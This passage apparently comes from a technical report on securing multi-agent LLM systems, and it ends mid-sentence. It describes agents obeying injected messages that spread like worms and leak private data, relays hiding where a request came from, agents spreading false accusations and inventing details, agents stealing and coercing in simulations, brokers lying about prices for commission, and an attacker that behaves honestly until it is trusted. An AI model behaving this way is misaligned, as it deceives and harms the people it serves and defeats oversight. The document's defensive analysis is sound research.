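In a prompt injection, the relay obeys the content it was supposed to carry, rather than just being influenced by it. If the content includes an instruction to pass it on, the next recipient receives the same instruction. Such messages spread much as computer worms have for decades, except that they exploit an agent's willingness to help instead of software bugs.

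Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, posted in forums, messaged each other and traded. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including variants of GPT-5. In one test, researchers sent a single message to one member of a group of six. The message reached all six, and each agent disclosed private data and forwarded the message to another agent it chose. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It used over 100 model calls, which the agents' users paid for, and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

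In another test, the relay rewrote a message so thoroughly that it hid where the request came from. An attacker asked one agent to collect information about another agent's user. The relay wrote its own friendlier, more detailed request instead of forwarding the original, and the target answered over five messages with medical and contact details. The target never learned of the attacker. The relay was only doing what it had been asked to do, and language models ordinarily reword what they pass on.

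A false accusation also grew as it spread. An attacker manipulated one agent into posting it and nudged a few others to support it, without ever posting anything itself. As the thread drew attention, more agents believed the accusation and repeated it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented supporting details.

Resistance to attacks spread through the same network. A few agents began to post warnings without being instructed to, and one wrote a set of privacy principles that became a top post. Other agents later used language from that post to refuse attacks that had worked before.

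Microsoft Research presents these as case studies and doesn't report how often each attack failed, so they show that such messages can spread but not how often. Single-agent tests may not help much with that question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injected instructions in Microsoft Research's separate marketplace experiments, while even GPT-5 struggled on the larger network. The models and attacks differed, so these results don't show that the network made the difference. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* offers some independent support. In its two-week study, twenty researchers tested agents in a live laboratory environment and saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

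### Emergence AI's simulated worlds

An agent may also pick up bad behaviour from the agents around it without receiving a specific malicious message. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a platform for watching agents long enough for small effects to build up. In the company's first study, in May 2026, ten agents ran in each of five simulated worlds for up to 15 days. The agents had the same roles and tools in every world, and only the underlying models differed.

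*Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no crimes in a world populated only by them, while Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 in theirs. In a fifth world, which mixed the models, Claude agents took up theft and coercion. Euronews (2026) reports 352 crimes in the mixed world and says the count levelled off after seven of the ten agents had died. It also reports that the researchers called the change in behavior "normative drift".

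A safety test on a relay may therefore not predict how it will behave among other models. But the evidence is thin, because there was only one mixed world and it differed from the Claude world in many ways, including whether other agents attacked or stole from the Claude agents first.

A second study, in September 2026, tested how agents respond to phishing and misinformation. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) describes eight simulations, while *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven worlds, which ran for 16 days. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. Barkley doesn't report how often agents passed on false claims, so the study doesn't provide a rate for a threat model.

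A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, gives an example of the misinformation: a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. The report also describes how agents running on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini agents' messages became wordy and full of jargon. If relays in a real system did the same, human auditors could find the messages hard to read even with a complete log.

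### Counting bad relays

Most threat models for relays assume a fixed limit on how many may misbehave, but the number grows when relays follow a message's instructions to spread it. Without signatures, six agents can tolerate at most one arbitrary fault, so a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol would have lost its guarantee in the test at Microsoft when the second agent obeyed the message.

A simple model shows how much depends on the share of agents that refuse. Suppose each agent that obeys a message passes it to m new agents, and each of those obeys with probability p. One compromised agent then creates mp more on average. If mp is less than 1, the message dies out after compromising an average of

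1/(1 − mp)

agents, including the first. With one new recipient each time and a 90% chance of obedience, that is ten agents. If the chance falls to 50%, it is two. But if each agent passes the message to two others and 90% obey, each generation is 1.8 times the size of the last, and the average total is almost 12 after three generations.

Microsoft Research proposes limiting how far and how fast messages may travel, which reduces m or stops the spread early. Training models to distrust instructions from their peers reduces p. Neither measure requires identifying the attacker. A threat model for such a system should specify how many relays an attacker can reach at the start, how many others each relay can contact, and how long operators need to notice and intervene.

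A threat model should also specify whether a compromised relay recovers. Some agents may behave normally again once the message leaves their context window. In another of Microsoft's tests, an agent added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, so deleting the original message would not have restored the agent.

### Telling lies from honest errors

Honest error makes deliberate lying harder to detect. Suppose the buyer discovers that the broker's agent misreported 10 prices in 100 deals. If the same model gets one price in 200 wrong when it forwards the same kind of offer with no commission at stake, the buyer has good reason to suspect the broker. If it gets one in ten wrong under those conditions, the buyer should expect about 10 false prices even from an honest broker.

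The direction of the errors is better evidence, but honest relays can also err consistently in one direction. The advertising agents left out limitations and exaggerated benefits, the gpt-oss models consistently dropped messages, and the recall agents moved towards the comments that one of them had read. Even if all the errors favour Y, a buyer still has to ask whether the model would favour Y without the commission, perhaps because the seller of Y writes more attractive descriptions.

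The test proposed earlier, which removes the commission and keeps the offers fixed, would answer that question, much as the matched runs did in the recall study. The model, prompt and message format must also stay the same, because changing any of them can change the honest error rate.

A dishonest relay can also pass off its lies as honest errors. If honest brokers misreport 5% of prices, a broker can lie about X in one of the twenty deals where X is cheaper, earn an extra 10, and look no worse than the rest. That lie would stand out if honest brokers almost never made mistakes, so making honest relays more accurate also makes dishonest ones easier to catch.

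## Redundancy in routes and in judgements

A buyer who can't tell a lie from an honest error can still catch both by getting the same information more than once and comparing the results. In route redundancy, exact copies of one message go through several relays, so any difference between the copies that arrive means something went wrong on the way. In judgement redundancy, several agents answer the same question and the buyer compares their answers, though honest agents may disagree or may agree on something false.

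Redundant routes and redundant judgements each protect against failures that the other misses. Extra routes can't correct a price that the sourcing agent misread. Three agents that each read the seller's quotation might catch the mistake, but only if they don't all misread it in the same way.

### One message over several routes

*MIRROR* applies the majority rule for disjoint routes to language model agents. It is meant for agents that communicate through brokers or gateways that can read and change what passes through them, and it doesn't require the agents to hold signing keys. A route is any separate delivery path, such as a different broker service. The scheme works as follows:

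1. The sending agent writes its message once. Software turns it into a fixed string of bytes, with a sequence number and a timestamp so that nobody can replay an old message as a new one.
2. The software computes a digest of this string, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if the message changes.
3. It uses an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1. It sends the full message and the digest over t + 1 of them, and only the digest over the other t.
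4. The recipient counts the digests that arrive. A route that misses the deadline counts as having reported nothing.
5. If more than half of all k routes report the same digest, the recipient accepts a full copy that matches it. Otherwise it rejects the message.

Suppose the buyer receives offers over five routes, three carrying full copies and two carrying only digests. Dishonest brokers control two of the routes with full copies and raise the price of X from 100 to 115. They can compute a correct digest for their false version, so each false copy looks valid on its own. But the buyer receives two digests for the false version and three for the genuine one, so it uses the one full copy that matches the majority.

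Sending digests over some of the routes saves bandwidth. A one-megabyte report would take five megabytes to send in full over five routes, but takes about three under this scheme.

Anyone can compute a digest, so it doesn't authenticate anything, and all the security comes from the honest majority of routes. Once that majority has determined the digest, an attacker who wants to replace the message would have to find a different one with the same digest, which nobody knows how to do for the hash function *MIRROR* uses. A signature would reveal tampering even on a single route, and *MIRROR* recommends signatures wherever agents already have keys.

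The theorem behind the scheme assumes that the sending and receiving agents are honest, that honest routes deliver identical bytes, and that an attacker controls fewer than half of the routes. Under these assumptions, the recipient has a negligible chance of accepting an altered message, and can recover the original whenever enough honest routes deliver it. An attacker who controls more than half of the routes can get any message accepted.

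Ordinary outages use up the same margin as hostile routes. If two of the five routes are hostile and a third is down, only two honest reports arrive, so the buyer rejects the message because it needs three that match. The attacker can't get the false price accepted either, since it controls only two routes.

### Routes that fail together

Five routes through the same provider offer no more protection than one if an attacker takes over the provider. *MIRROR* therefore sorts routes into shared-failure groups, which are sets of routes that fail together when a shared dependency fails. The system can survive the loss of any one group only if no group contains a majority of the routes. Five routes split 2, 2 and 1 among three providers meet this condition.

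That split can't tolerate a second failure. Any two of the three providers together carry at least three routes, so if one provider is hostile and another is down, the message doesn't get through. Five providers with one route each would tolerate any two failures.

A designer can check the rule before deployment, but only for known dependencies. Two providers may resell the same infrastructure without disclosing it, in which case a 2, 2, 1 split that looks safe is actually a 4, 1 split.

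### Tests of *MIRROR*

The tests used an attacker that intercepts a message and has a language model rewrite it. The attacker tried to change the answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and to insert a malicious function into the code for two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. The alternative defence was a judge, a language model that reads each message and blocks suspicious ones. The table shows results for two software frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, averaged over four arrangements of agents. The last column applies when the attacker controls fewer than half of five routes.

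| Task | Framework | Attacks that succeed with no defence | Attacks that get past the judge | Harmless outputs the judge blocks | Attacks that get past *MIRROR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | AutoGen | 60.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU | CAMEL | 30.2% | 0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| MBPP | AutoGen | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP | CAMEL | 27.5% | 0% | 44.2% | 0% |
| HumanEval | AutoGen | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
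| HumanEval | CAMEL | 37.0% | 0% | 40.9% | 0% |

The judge stopped nearly every attack, but in CAMEL it did so partly by blocking a lot of harmless work. In a further test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system. The routing scheme used no extra tokens because it makes no additional model calls.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, as *MIRROR* acknowledges. With two hostile routes out of five, the honest copies always win the vote, and with three they always lose, so attack success jumped from 0% to 100%. The tests confirm that the software does what the theorem requires. They don't show that real routes fail independently, because all the test routes ran through one backend and so form a single shared-failure group under the paper's rule. The paper also reports no delay measurements or comparison with signatures.

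Because the scheme compares exact bytes, an honest relay that rephrases the message counts against the genuine version. The scheme suits a broker who should forward two offers unchanged, but it can't check a subagent whose job is to summarise forty pages.

### Comparing answers instead of copies

When several agents work on a question separately, their answers rarely match word for word. A protocol needs rules for deciding which answers agree and which agent's answer gets more weight.

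*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called CP-WBFT, in which every agent reports an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie. If two agents answer "1" with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third answers "2" with a confidence of 0.8, the group's answer is "2".

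Zheng and colleagues report success with six faulty agents out of seven, whereas the classical limit is fewer than a third. But their faulty agents seem to have been weak models rather than models that deliberately gave false answers. In one test, the seven agents averaged 70% correct before exchanging messages, which couldn't happen if six of them always answered falsely. The classical limit covers agents that may do anything, including misreport their confidence, so these results don't contradict it. The tests also used only ten problems per dataset, chosen because strong models solved them and weak ones tended to fail.

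A second version of the protocol estimates confidence from the model's internal activity instead of a reported number, using a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers. This version performed best, but a buyer can't use it on a broker's agent without access to the internal activity of the broker's model.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have the recipient judge each answer instead of the sender. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

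1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives, using its own model.
3. It looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards the worst of them, up to a limit of F.
4. It writes a new answer, taking into account the ones it kept and their scores, and scores the result.

F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent should have to tolerate. A lying agent can still send a persuasive wrong answer, but it can't raise its weight by claiming to be certain.

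Discarding messages can disconnect a network. In a star, an outer agent receives answers only from the hub, so if F is 1 and it discards the hub's answer, it has no answers from other agents. Lee and colleagues therefore require an (F + 1)-robust network. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents within it, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. If every agent in an (F + 1)-robust network ignores up to F neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others. Seven agents that can all talk to each other form a 4-robust network, which allows an F of 3.

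Lee and colleagues compared the two protocols in groups of seven agents over six rounds. In most tests, four agents ran on a strong model, two ran on a weak one, and one was an adversary that sent a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1. In the HMMT test, a set of competition mathematics problems, the group had four strong agents and three adversaries. The table shows results for fully connected groups.

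| Problems | Strong model | Average agent accuracy, CP-WBFT | Average agent accuracy, SAC | Group majority correct, CP-WBFT | Group majority correct, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 commonsense | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% | 0% | 76.7% |
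| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

A single adversary can defeat CP-WBFT because the protocol compares average confidence before the number of supporters. One agent that claims to be certain therefore beats six that honestly report a confidence of 0.9. This attack targets reported confidence, so it doesn't test the version that uses the model's internal activity.

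The results for SAC are much better, but a plain vote would sometimes have done as well or better. In the HMMT test, four of the seven agents were strong and solved every problem before they heard from any other agent, so a majority vote at that point would have been right every time. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was right 93.3% of the time. With six rounds, SAC also needs 91 model calls, while a vote needs seven.

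Discussion did help in another test, on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where the weak agents in a fully connected group improved from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%.

SAC guarantees that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high, in that agent's own judgement, as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. A false answer that the agent finds convincing also meets this condition. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven or nine agents, and it didn't adapt its answers to fool the scorers.

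### Separate workers and evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that uses separate agents to answer questions and to judge the answers. Workers answer a question without seeing each other's answers. Evaluators score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then returns the answer with the highest combined score.

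A dishonest evaluator can shift an average a long way but has less effect on a median. In one example, eight honest evaluators scored the best answer between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a dishonest one scored it 0. The plain average was 78.9, while the geometric median was 88.2, close to the honest evaluators' average of 88.8.

On 100 questions, the selected answers were right 71% of the time. Jo and Park compare this with 64% and 50% for two voting systems that accept or reject a leader's proposal. They didn't run either system; they got those figures by assuming which of the workers' answers each vote would have accepted.

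Jo and Park also added dishonest evaluators to the eight honest ones. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the dishonest worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. An honest majority limits how far dishonest scores can move the median, but if the honest scores are spread out, the median may still move enough to change the winner. The honest evaluators also made mistakes, ranking one wrong answer fourth out of ten, above two correct ones.

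### One stubborn agent

Agents that discuss a question before they vote can influence each other, and one of them can exploit this. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. In each round, an agent's belief becomes

γ × (its starting belief) + (1 − γ) × [α × (its current belief) + (1 − α) × (the weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs)].

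Here γ measures how firmly an agent holds on to its starting belief, and α measures how much it resists changing its current one. If γ is zero for every honest agent and one attacker never changes its belief, all the agents connected to the attacker eventually adopt that belief, even if the attacker is neither competent nor well regarded.

If honest agents keep some attachment to their starting beliefs, the outcome depends on the attacker's position. Let ψ be the share of an honest agent's final belief that comes from its neighbours. An attacker at the hub of a star is the only neighbour that the outer agents have, so each of them ends up with

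(1 − ψ) × (its own starting belief) + ψ × (the attacker's belief).

An attacker elsewhere has to compete with other agents for influence. The table gives the attacker's share of the average final belief in a group of six agents, assuming that ψ is one half and that honest agents weight all their neighbours equally. The last column shows how often the attack worked when Abedini and colleagues tried it on language models.

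| Attacker's position | Attacker's share of the final belief in the model | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 31% | 33% |
| Outer agent in a star | 23% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things and the value of ψ is only an example, so the close match in size is a coincidence. The model predicts the same order for any ψ. In the experiments, the attacker received a random wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and instructions to defend it for ten rounds. Attack success is the share of honest agents' correct starting answers that had become wrong by the end, counting only questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker.

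An orchestrator that handles all communication between subagents is the hub of a star network. It is a single point of failure for message delivery, and these results suggest that it is also the most damaging position for a persuasive, deceptive agent. Adding honest agents helps least when the deceptive agent is at the hub, because the outer agents still receive messages only from the hub.

Abedini and colleagues then gave each agent a trust score, based on its answers to ten warm-up questions with known solutions, and told agents to follow the most trusted ones. This reduced attack success for GPT-5 mini from 19% to 2%. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied afterwards, success rose to 83%. For gpt-oss-120b it rose to 95%, from 9% with no defence. Continuing to check a random fifth of the questions reduced these figures to 35% and 15%, still higher than without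 the defence. A self-interested broker has the same reason to behave well until it has earned the buyer's trust.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs. However, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that language model agents also have biases that don't depend on their starting opinions, which the model leaves out. If agents share such a bias, they may all drift toward the same wrong answer even without an attacker.

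### When errors coincide

Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

If all five agents always fail together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent. For an intermediate case, suppose the agents are all right or all wrong together on half of the questions and independent on the rest.

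| | Five agents | Fifteen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Shared errors on half of the questions | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| Always fail together | 20% | 20% |

With shared errors on half of the questions, the majority is wrong at least 10% of the time, however many agents vote. Increasing the number of agents from five to fifteen removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

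When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, which covered 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

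Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard. On the second, they agreed about 7 points more often, and having the same basic architecture added another 8. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The study's models are now old, but this pattern gives no reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

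Kim and colleagues also found two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers know of no published connection between the two models, so a designer would have had good reason to put them in separate shared-failure groups, but that grouping would have been wrong.

More recent measurements point the same way:

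- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time.
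- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence, so a protocol that trusts confident agents would not have filtered them out. The sample was small, and the tendency to choose the same wrong option wasn't statistically significant.

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They both miss 10 of the same questions, and on 6 of those they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' measure is 6 out of 10, or 60%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by all the questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 6 out of 30, or 20%. The second figure is more useful for designing a vote, because it also reflects how often the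 models fail on the same questions.

That paper also points out that some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models may choose the same one because the question is misleading rather than because the models are alike. If the models have similar training, using a different model may help, but if the question or the source document is misleading, a different model may well make the same mistake. In that case, it would be better to give the agents different evidence. One could read the quotation for X while another checks the seller's price list and a third looks at last month's invoice.

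All these figures come from tests of what models know, and models that forward messages may fail together more or less often than models in those tests. Multiple-choice questions also make matching errors more likely because they have only a few wrong options. Two agents that independently misread a price would rarely arrive at the same false number, so matching prices are stronger evidence than matching multiple-choice answers, unless both agents read the same faulty source.

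### Redundancy against self-interest

Relays can also fail together because they share a motive, like the brokers on commission whose matching lies met the buyer's quorum. Suppose the seller of Y pays all three of the buyer's brokers 10 if the buyer takes Y, and X costs 100. The brokers then form one shared-failure group, even if they use different providers and models.

Brokers who lie independently may report different figures. One might report 112, another 115 and a third 120, whereas honest brokers would all report the same price. A buyer who compares the figures would see that something is wrong, but one who only asks which offer is cheaper would get the answer "Y" three times. The brokers could avoid the discrepancy by agreeing on a figure in advance, and brokers whose agents run on the same model might choose the same figure without any contact.

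The buyer can discourage lying by dropping any broker who disagrees with the majority, but only if the majority is honest. If two brokers truthfully report 100, a third that reports 115 is outvoted and dropped. But if two report 115, the same happens to a third that reports 100. Lying is therefore stable as well, and it earns each broker 10, whereas honesty would earn nothing.

Redundancy makes corruption more expensive. If each bribe costs 10, the seller of Y must spend 10 to corrupt a single broker, 20 to corrupt two out of three and 30 to corrupt three out of five. If the seller's profit on Y is 25, five brokers are enough to make bribery unprofitable, provided the brokers don't accept less and have no other reason to favour Y.

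A better defence is to choose brokers with opposing biases. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Both know the facts, and the second hears what the first says. The decision maker never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, a further round of rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal all the facts.

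In the earlier ordering example, a buyer who already listens to an agent that wants 10 extra units learns nothing more by adding an agent that wants 20 extra. An agent that wants 10 fewer units would help, because it has a reason to contradict exaggerated figures.

This result doesn't carry over directly to brokers on commission, because they don't care what X costs. Suppose one broker earns 10 if the buyer takes Y, and the other earns 10 if the buyer takes X. If nobody can check their reports, each will always make the option that pays them look cheaper, so the buyer hears the same disagreement in every deal and learns nothing from it.

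The disagreement becomes useful once the buyer can phone the seller of X to check the price. Suppose the buyer phones whenever the reports differ, and a broker caught lying loses future business. When X costs 100, the broker paid on X benefits from the truth and reports it. If the other broker reports 115, the buyer phones and the lie earns nothing. When X costs 120, the roles are reversed. Neither broker gains by lying if the other is honest, so the reports should match and the buyer should rarely have to phone. With a single broker, the buyer would have to keep checking at random.

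The brokers also have little reason to agree on a lie, because every lie that wins one of them a commission costs the other the same amount. That changes if the commissions are unequal. If Y pays 30 and X pays 10, the first broker could pay the second 15 to go along with a false price, and both would be better off.

Honest mistakes make this arrangement more work for the buyer. If each broker accidentally misreports 5% of prices, the reports will differ in about 10% of deals, and the buyer will have to phone each time and avoid punishing honest brokers. Opposed interests also don't protect against errors that both brokers share. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same misleading quotation may report the same false price, even though one of them would have profited from the truth.

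A small change to Huang and colleagues' drone experiment would test whether language model agents expose each other in this way. In the original experiment, Agent 2 learned each cell's value only from Agent 1. The new version would add a second relay that reports on the same cells and scores points whenever Agent 2 does well. If opposed interests work as the theory predicts, the second relay should report the true values of the two best cells, and Agent 1 should stop lying about them once Agent 2 can check a cell before choosing.

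## Signatures, logs and provenance

Comparing reports requires more than one relay. If a message passes through a single relay, a source with a signing key can still protect it. Requiring the relay to keep signed records also makes its deviations harder to deny.

The source uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the exact bytes of a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't use that key to produce a new one. A valid signature therefore proves that someone who held the private key signed exactly this text.

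A signature doesn't prove that the signed text is true. If the sourcing agent misreads X's price as 120, it will sign 120. A signature also doesn't show whether the message is recent, whether the source sent others, or who owns the key. And if the seller of X hides a line in its offer telling the buyer's model to skip the price comparison, the signature will cover that line too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the more general claim that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another layer.

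### Which deviations a signature stops

The table assumes that the source signs each message and that the recipient knows the source's public key.

| Deviation | Effect of the source's signature | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a signed message | Stops it | – |
| Inventing a message from the source | Stops it | – |
| Adding false comments of the relay's own | None | Discard unsigned text |
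| Replaying an old message | None | A request number and expiry date in the signed text |
| Delaying a message | None | A deadline, and signed receipts |
| Equivocation by the source | Makes it provable afterwards | Recipients who compare messages |
| Equivocation by the relay | Stops it from showing different prices, but not from showing different selections | A signed count of messages |
| Dropping or selecting messages | None | A signed count of messages |
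| Summarising | The signature no longer fits | See below |

Whether signatures stop the broker from inventing an offer depends on which keys the buyer accepts. If the buyer accepts offers signed by any seller, the broker can create a key for a seller that doesn't exist and sign an offer at 140 to make Y look cheap.

To prevent replays, the buyer can send a new number with each request and accept only offers that contain it.

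When the source itself sends conflicting signed messages to different recipients, its signatures serve mainly as evidence. As with the commander who signed two conflicting orders, the recipients can prove the contradiction once they compare messages, but they may already have acted on them.

A failed signature check is weaker evidence because the buyer learns that the message isn't what the source signed, but not who changed it. The broker can blame a faulty connection or accuse the source of sending a bad signature.

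### A signed count of offers

Suppose the sourcing agent signs two separate offers for request 731, X at 100 and Y at 110. The broker can't change either price, but it can still drop X and forward only Y. Signing both offers as one message prevents this, but offers sent separately need another safeguard.

Numbering the offers reveals a missing one only some of the time. A broker might withhold the offer for X. The buyer will notice the gap if that was offer 1, but not if it was offer 2, because offer 1 alone looks complete. Signing "offer 1 of 2" and "offer 2 of 2" solves this, because either offer shows that there is another. Each offer also has to include the request number. Otherwise the broker could fill the gap with an old offer for X at 120 that has the right position.

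The sourcing agent may not know the total number of offers when it signs the first one, for example if sellers reply throughout the day. In that case, it can sign a closing statement later, such as "request 731 closed at 17:00 with two offers". The buyer waits for the statement and for as many offers as it lists. A broker that withholds the statement delays the purchase and its own commission.

A signed count of the offers only works if someone other than the broker sees them all. If the sellers send their offers straight to the broker, neither knows how many others have replied, so neither can sign a total. The count also can't reveal a third seller that the sourcing agent never contacted.

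### When the relay writes a summary

Changing one comma in a message invalidates its signature. Software can remove some harmless differences before signing. For structured data, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* prescribes a standard form, with fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so a signature stays valid when only the layout changes. English prose has no such standard form, so a program can't convert two faithful summaries of the same message into identical text for signing.

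A designer can get around this in three ways. The simplest is for the relay to attach the signed original to its summary. The recipient can then check the summary against the original, but reading every original defeats the purpose of summarising, and a recipient that never opens the original gets no protection. As a reasonable compromise, ordinary software can check the few facts that determine the decision, such as prices, and the model can open the original only when a lot is at stake. If the original is large, the relay can pass on a reference to a stored file and a digest signed by the source. This fits Anthropic's advice that subagents save their reports as files, and the digest would let the lead agent detect any later change to a file.

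The relay could instead quote signed passages. The source computes a digest of each passage and signs the list of digests. The relay then forwards the signed list with the passages it considers relevant. The recipient can check every quotation and can see that it received, say, 3 passages out of 40, but not what the other 37 contain. A relay could quote "the jacket is waterproof" and omit the next passage, which limits the claim to light rain. The source should therefore keep a claim and its qualifications in the same passage, and the recipient should specify which passages it always needs.

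A similar technique, selective disclosure, lets someone reveal some signed fields and withhold others. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed it to protect privacy in the documents agents use to describe themselves. Another draft has since replaced it. When a relay earns a commission, the buyer has to worry about it withholding fields, so the scheme would need a list of mandatory fields before it could protect a buyer.

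A relay can sign its own summary, along with digests of the documents it worked from. This prevents it from later denying what it wrote or which documents it had, though the summary may still be inaccurate. For example, if a broker signs "X costs 115" and lists the digest of the source's signed offer of 100, the two documents together prove that the summary is false. They don't prove that the broker lied, since an honest model can also misread a price. A contract can avoid that question by making the broker's owner pay for any false price, whatever the cause.

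Signing a summary does much less to prevent slant, because a claim such as "Y is the safer choice" contradicts nothing in the original offers. The buyer can reduce this problem by requiring every signed summary to answer fixed questions, such as how many offers the broker received and what the lowest price was. To hide X, the broker then has to sign a false number.

Of the three options, only the first lets the recipient find out what the relay left out. Quoting suits documents whose exact wording matters, such as contracts. A signed summary takes the recipient the least work, but it deters a relay from misreporting only if someone keeps the originals and sometimes compares them. The options can be combined, as when a broker signs a one-line recommendation and attaches both signed offers, which are short.

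### What a provenance record leaves out

The list of digests in a signed summary is a simple form of provenance, a record of where content came from and who has handled it. It shows which documents the relay had, but not which of them influenced a particular sentence.

Conventional software can label a piece of data and track that label through a program. Ko and colleagues argue that this fails for language models, because a model mixes all its inputs together and the label is lost. They conclude that it is nearly impossible to work out which input led to a given action.

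That conclusion may be a little too strong. Someone who has the inputs can remove one, run the model again, and see if the answer changes. Hsu and colleagues did essentially this when they compared agents that had read social media comments with agents that hadn't. But this test takes repeated runs, and it shows how an input affects the model in general rather than whether that input caused a particular sentence.

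### Encryption that ends at a gateway

Companies often route agent traffic through a gateway, which may inspect messages, record them or direct them to the right service. The sender's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, as it would at any relay that reads messages, and the gateway uses a separate encrypted connection to the recipient.

Suppose the gateway changes X's price from 100 to 115 and encrypts the false offer for the recipient as usual. The recipient's software correctly confirms that nobody altered the message after it left the gateway. The source's signature would reveal the change because it covers the message itself and doesn't depend on which connection carried it.

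Encrypted connections also provide poor evidence in a dispute. Both ends of a TLS connection share the secret keys that protect the traffic, so a recipient who shows a stored message to a third party could have written it themselves. IETF's *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), a draft proposal for agent protocols, lists this among the gaps in existing protocols, which secure each hop and authenticate the caller but don't provide evidence that would keep a party from later denying what it asserted.

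Encrypting messages from source to recipient would prevent the gateway from reading them. That works for a relay that only delivers messages, but a relay that summarises them has to read them.

### PeerReview

A signed count tells the buyer that an offer is missing, but not whether the broker withheld it or never received it. PeerReview, a system for holding computers to account when different organisations own them, can usually settle such disputes. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, require every node to keep a log of all the messages it sends and receives. Each entry k has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k such as "sent" or "received", and content c_k. The node also computes a digest, or hash, for each entry:

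h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k)).

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the parts together. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. When a node signs its latest hash, it commits to its entire log up to that point.

In the broker example, the system would work as follows:

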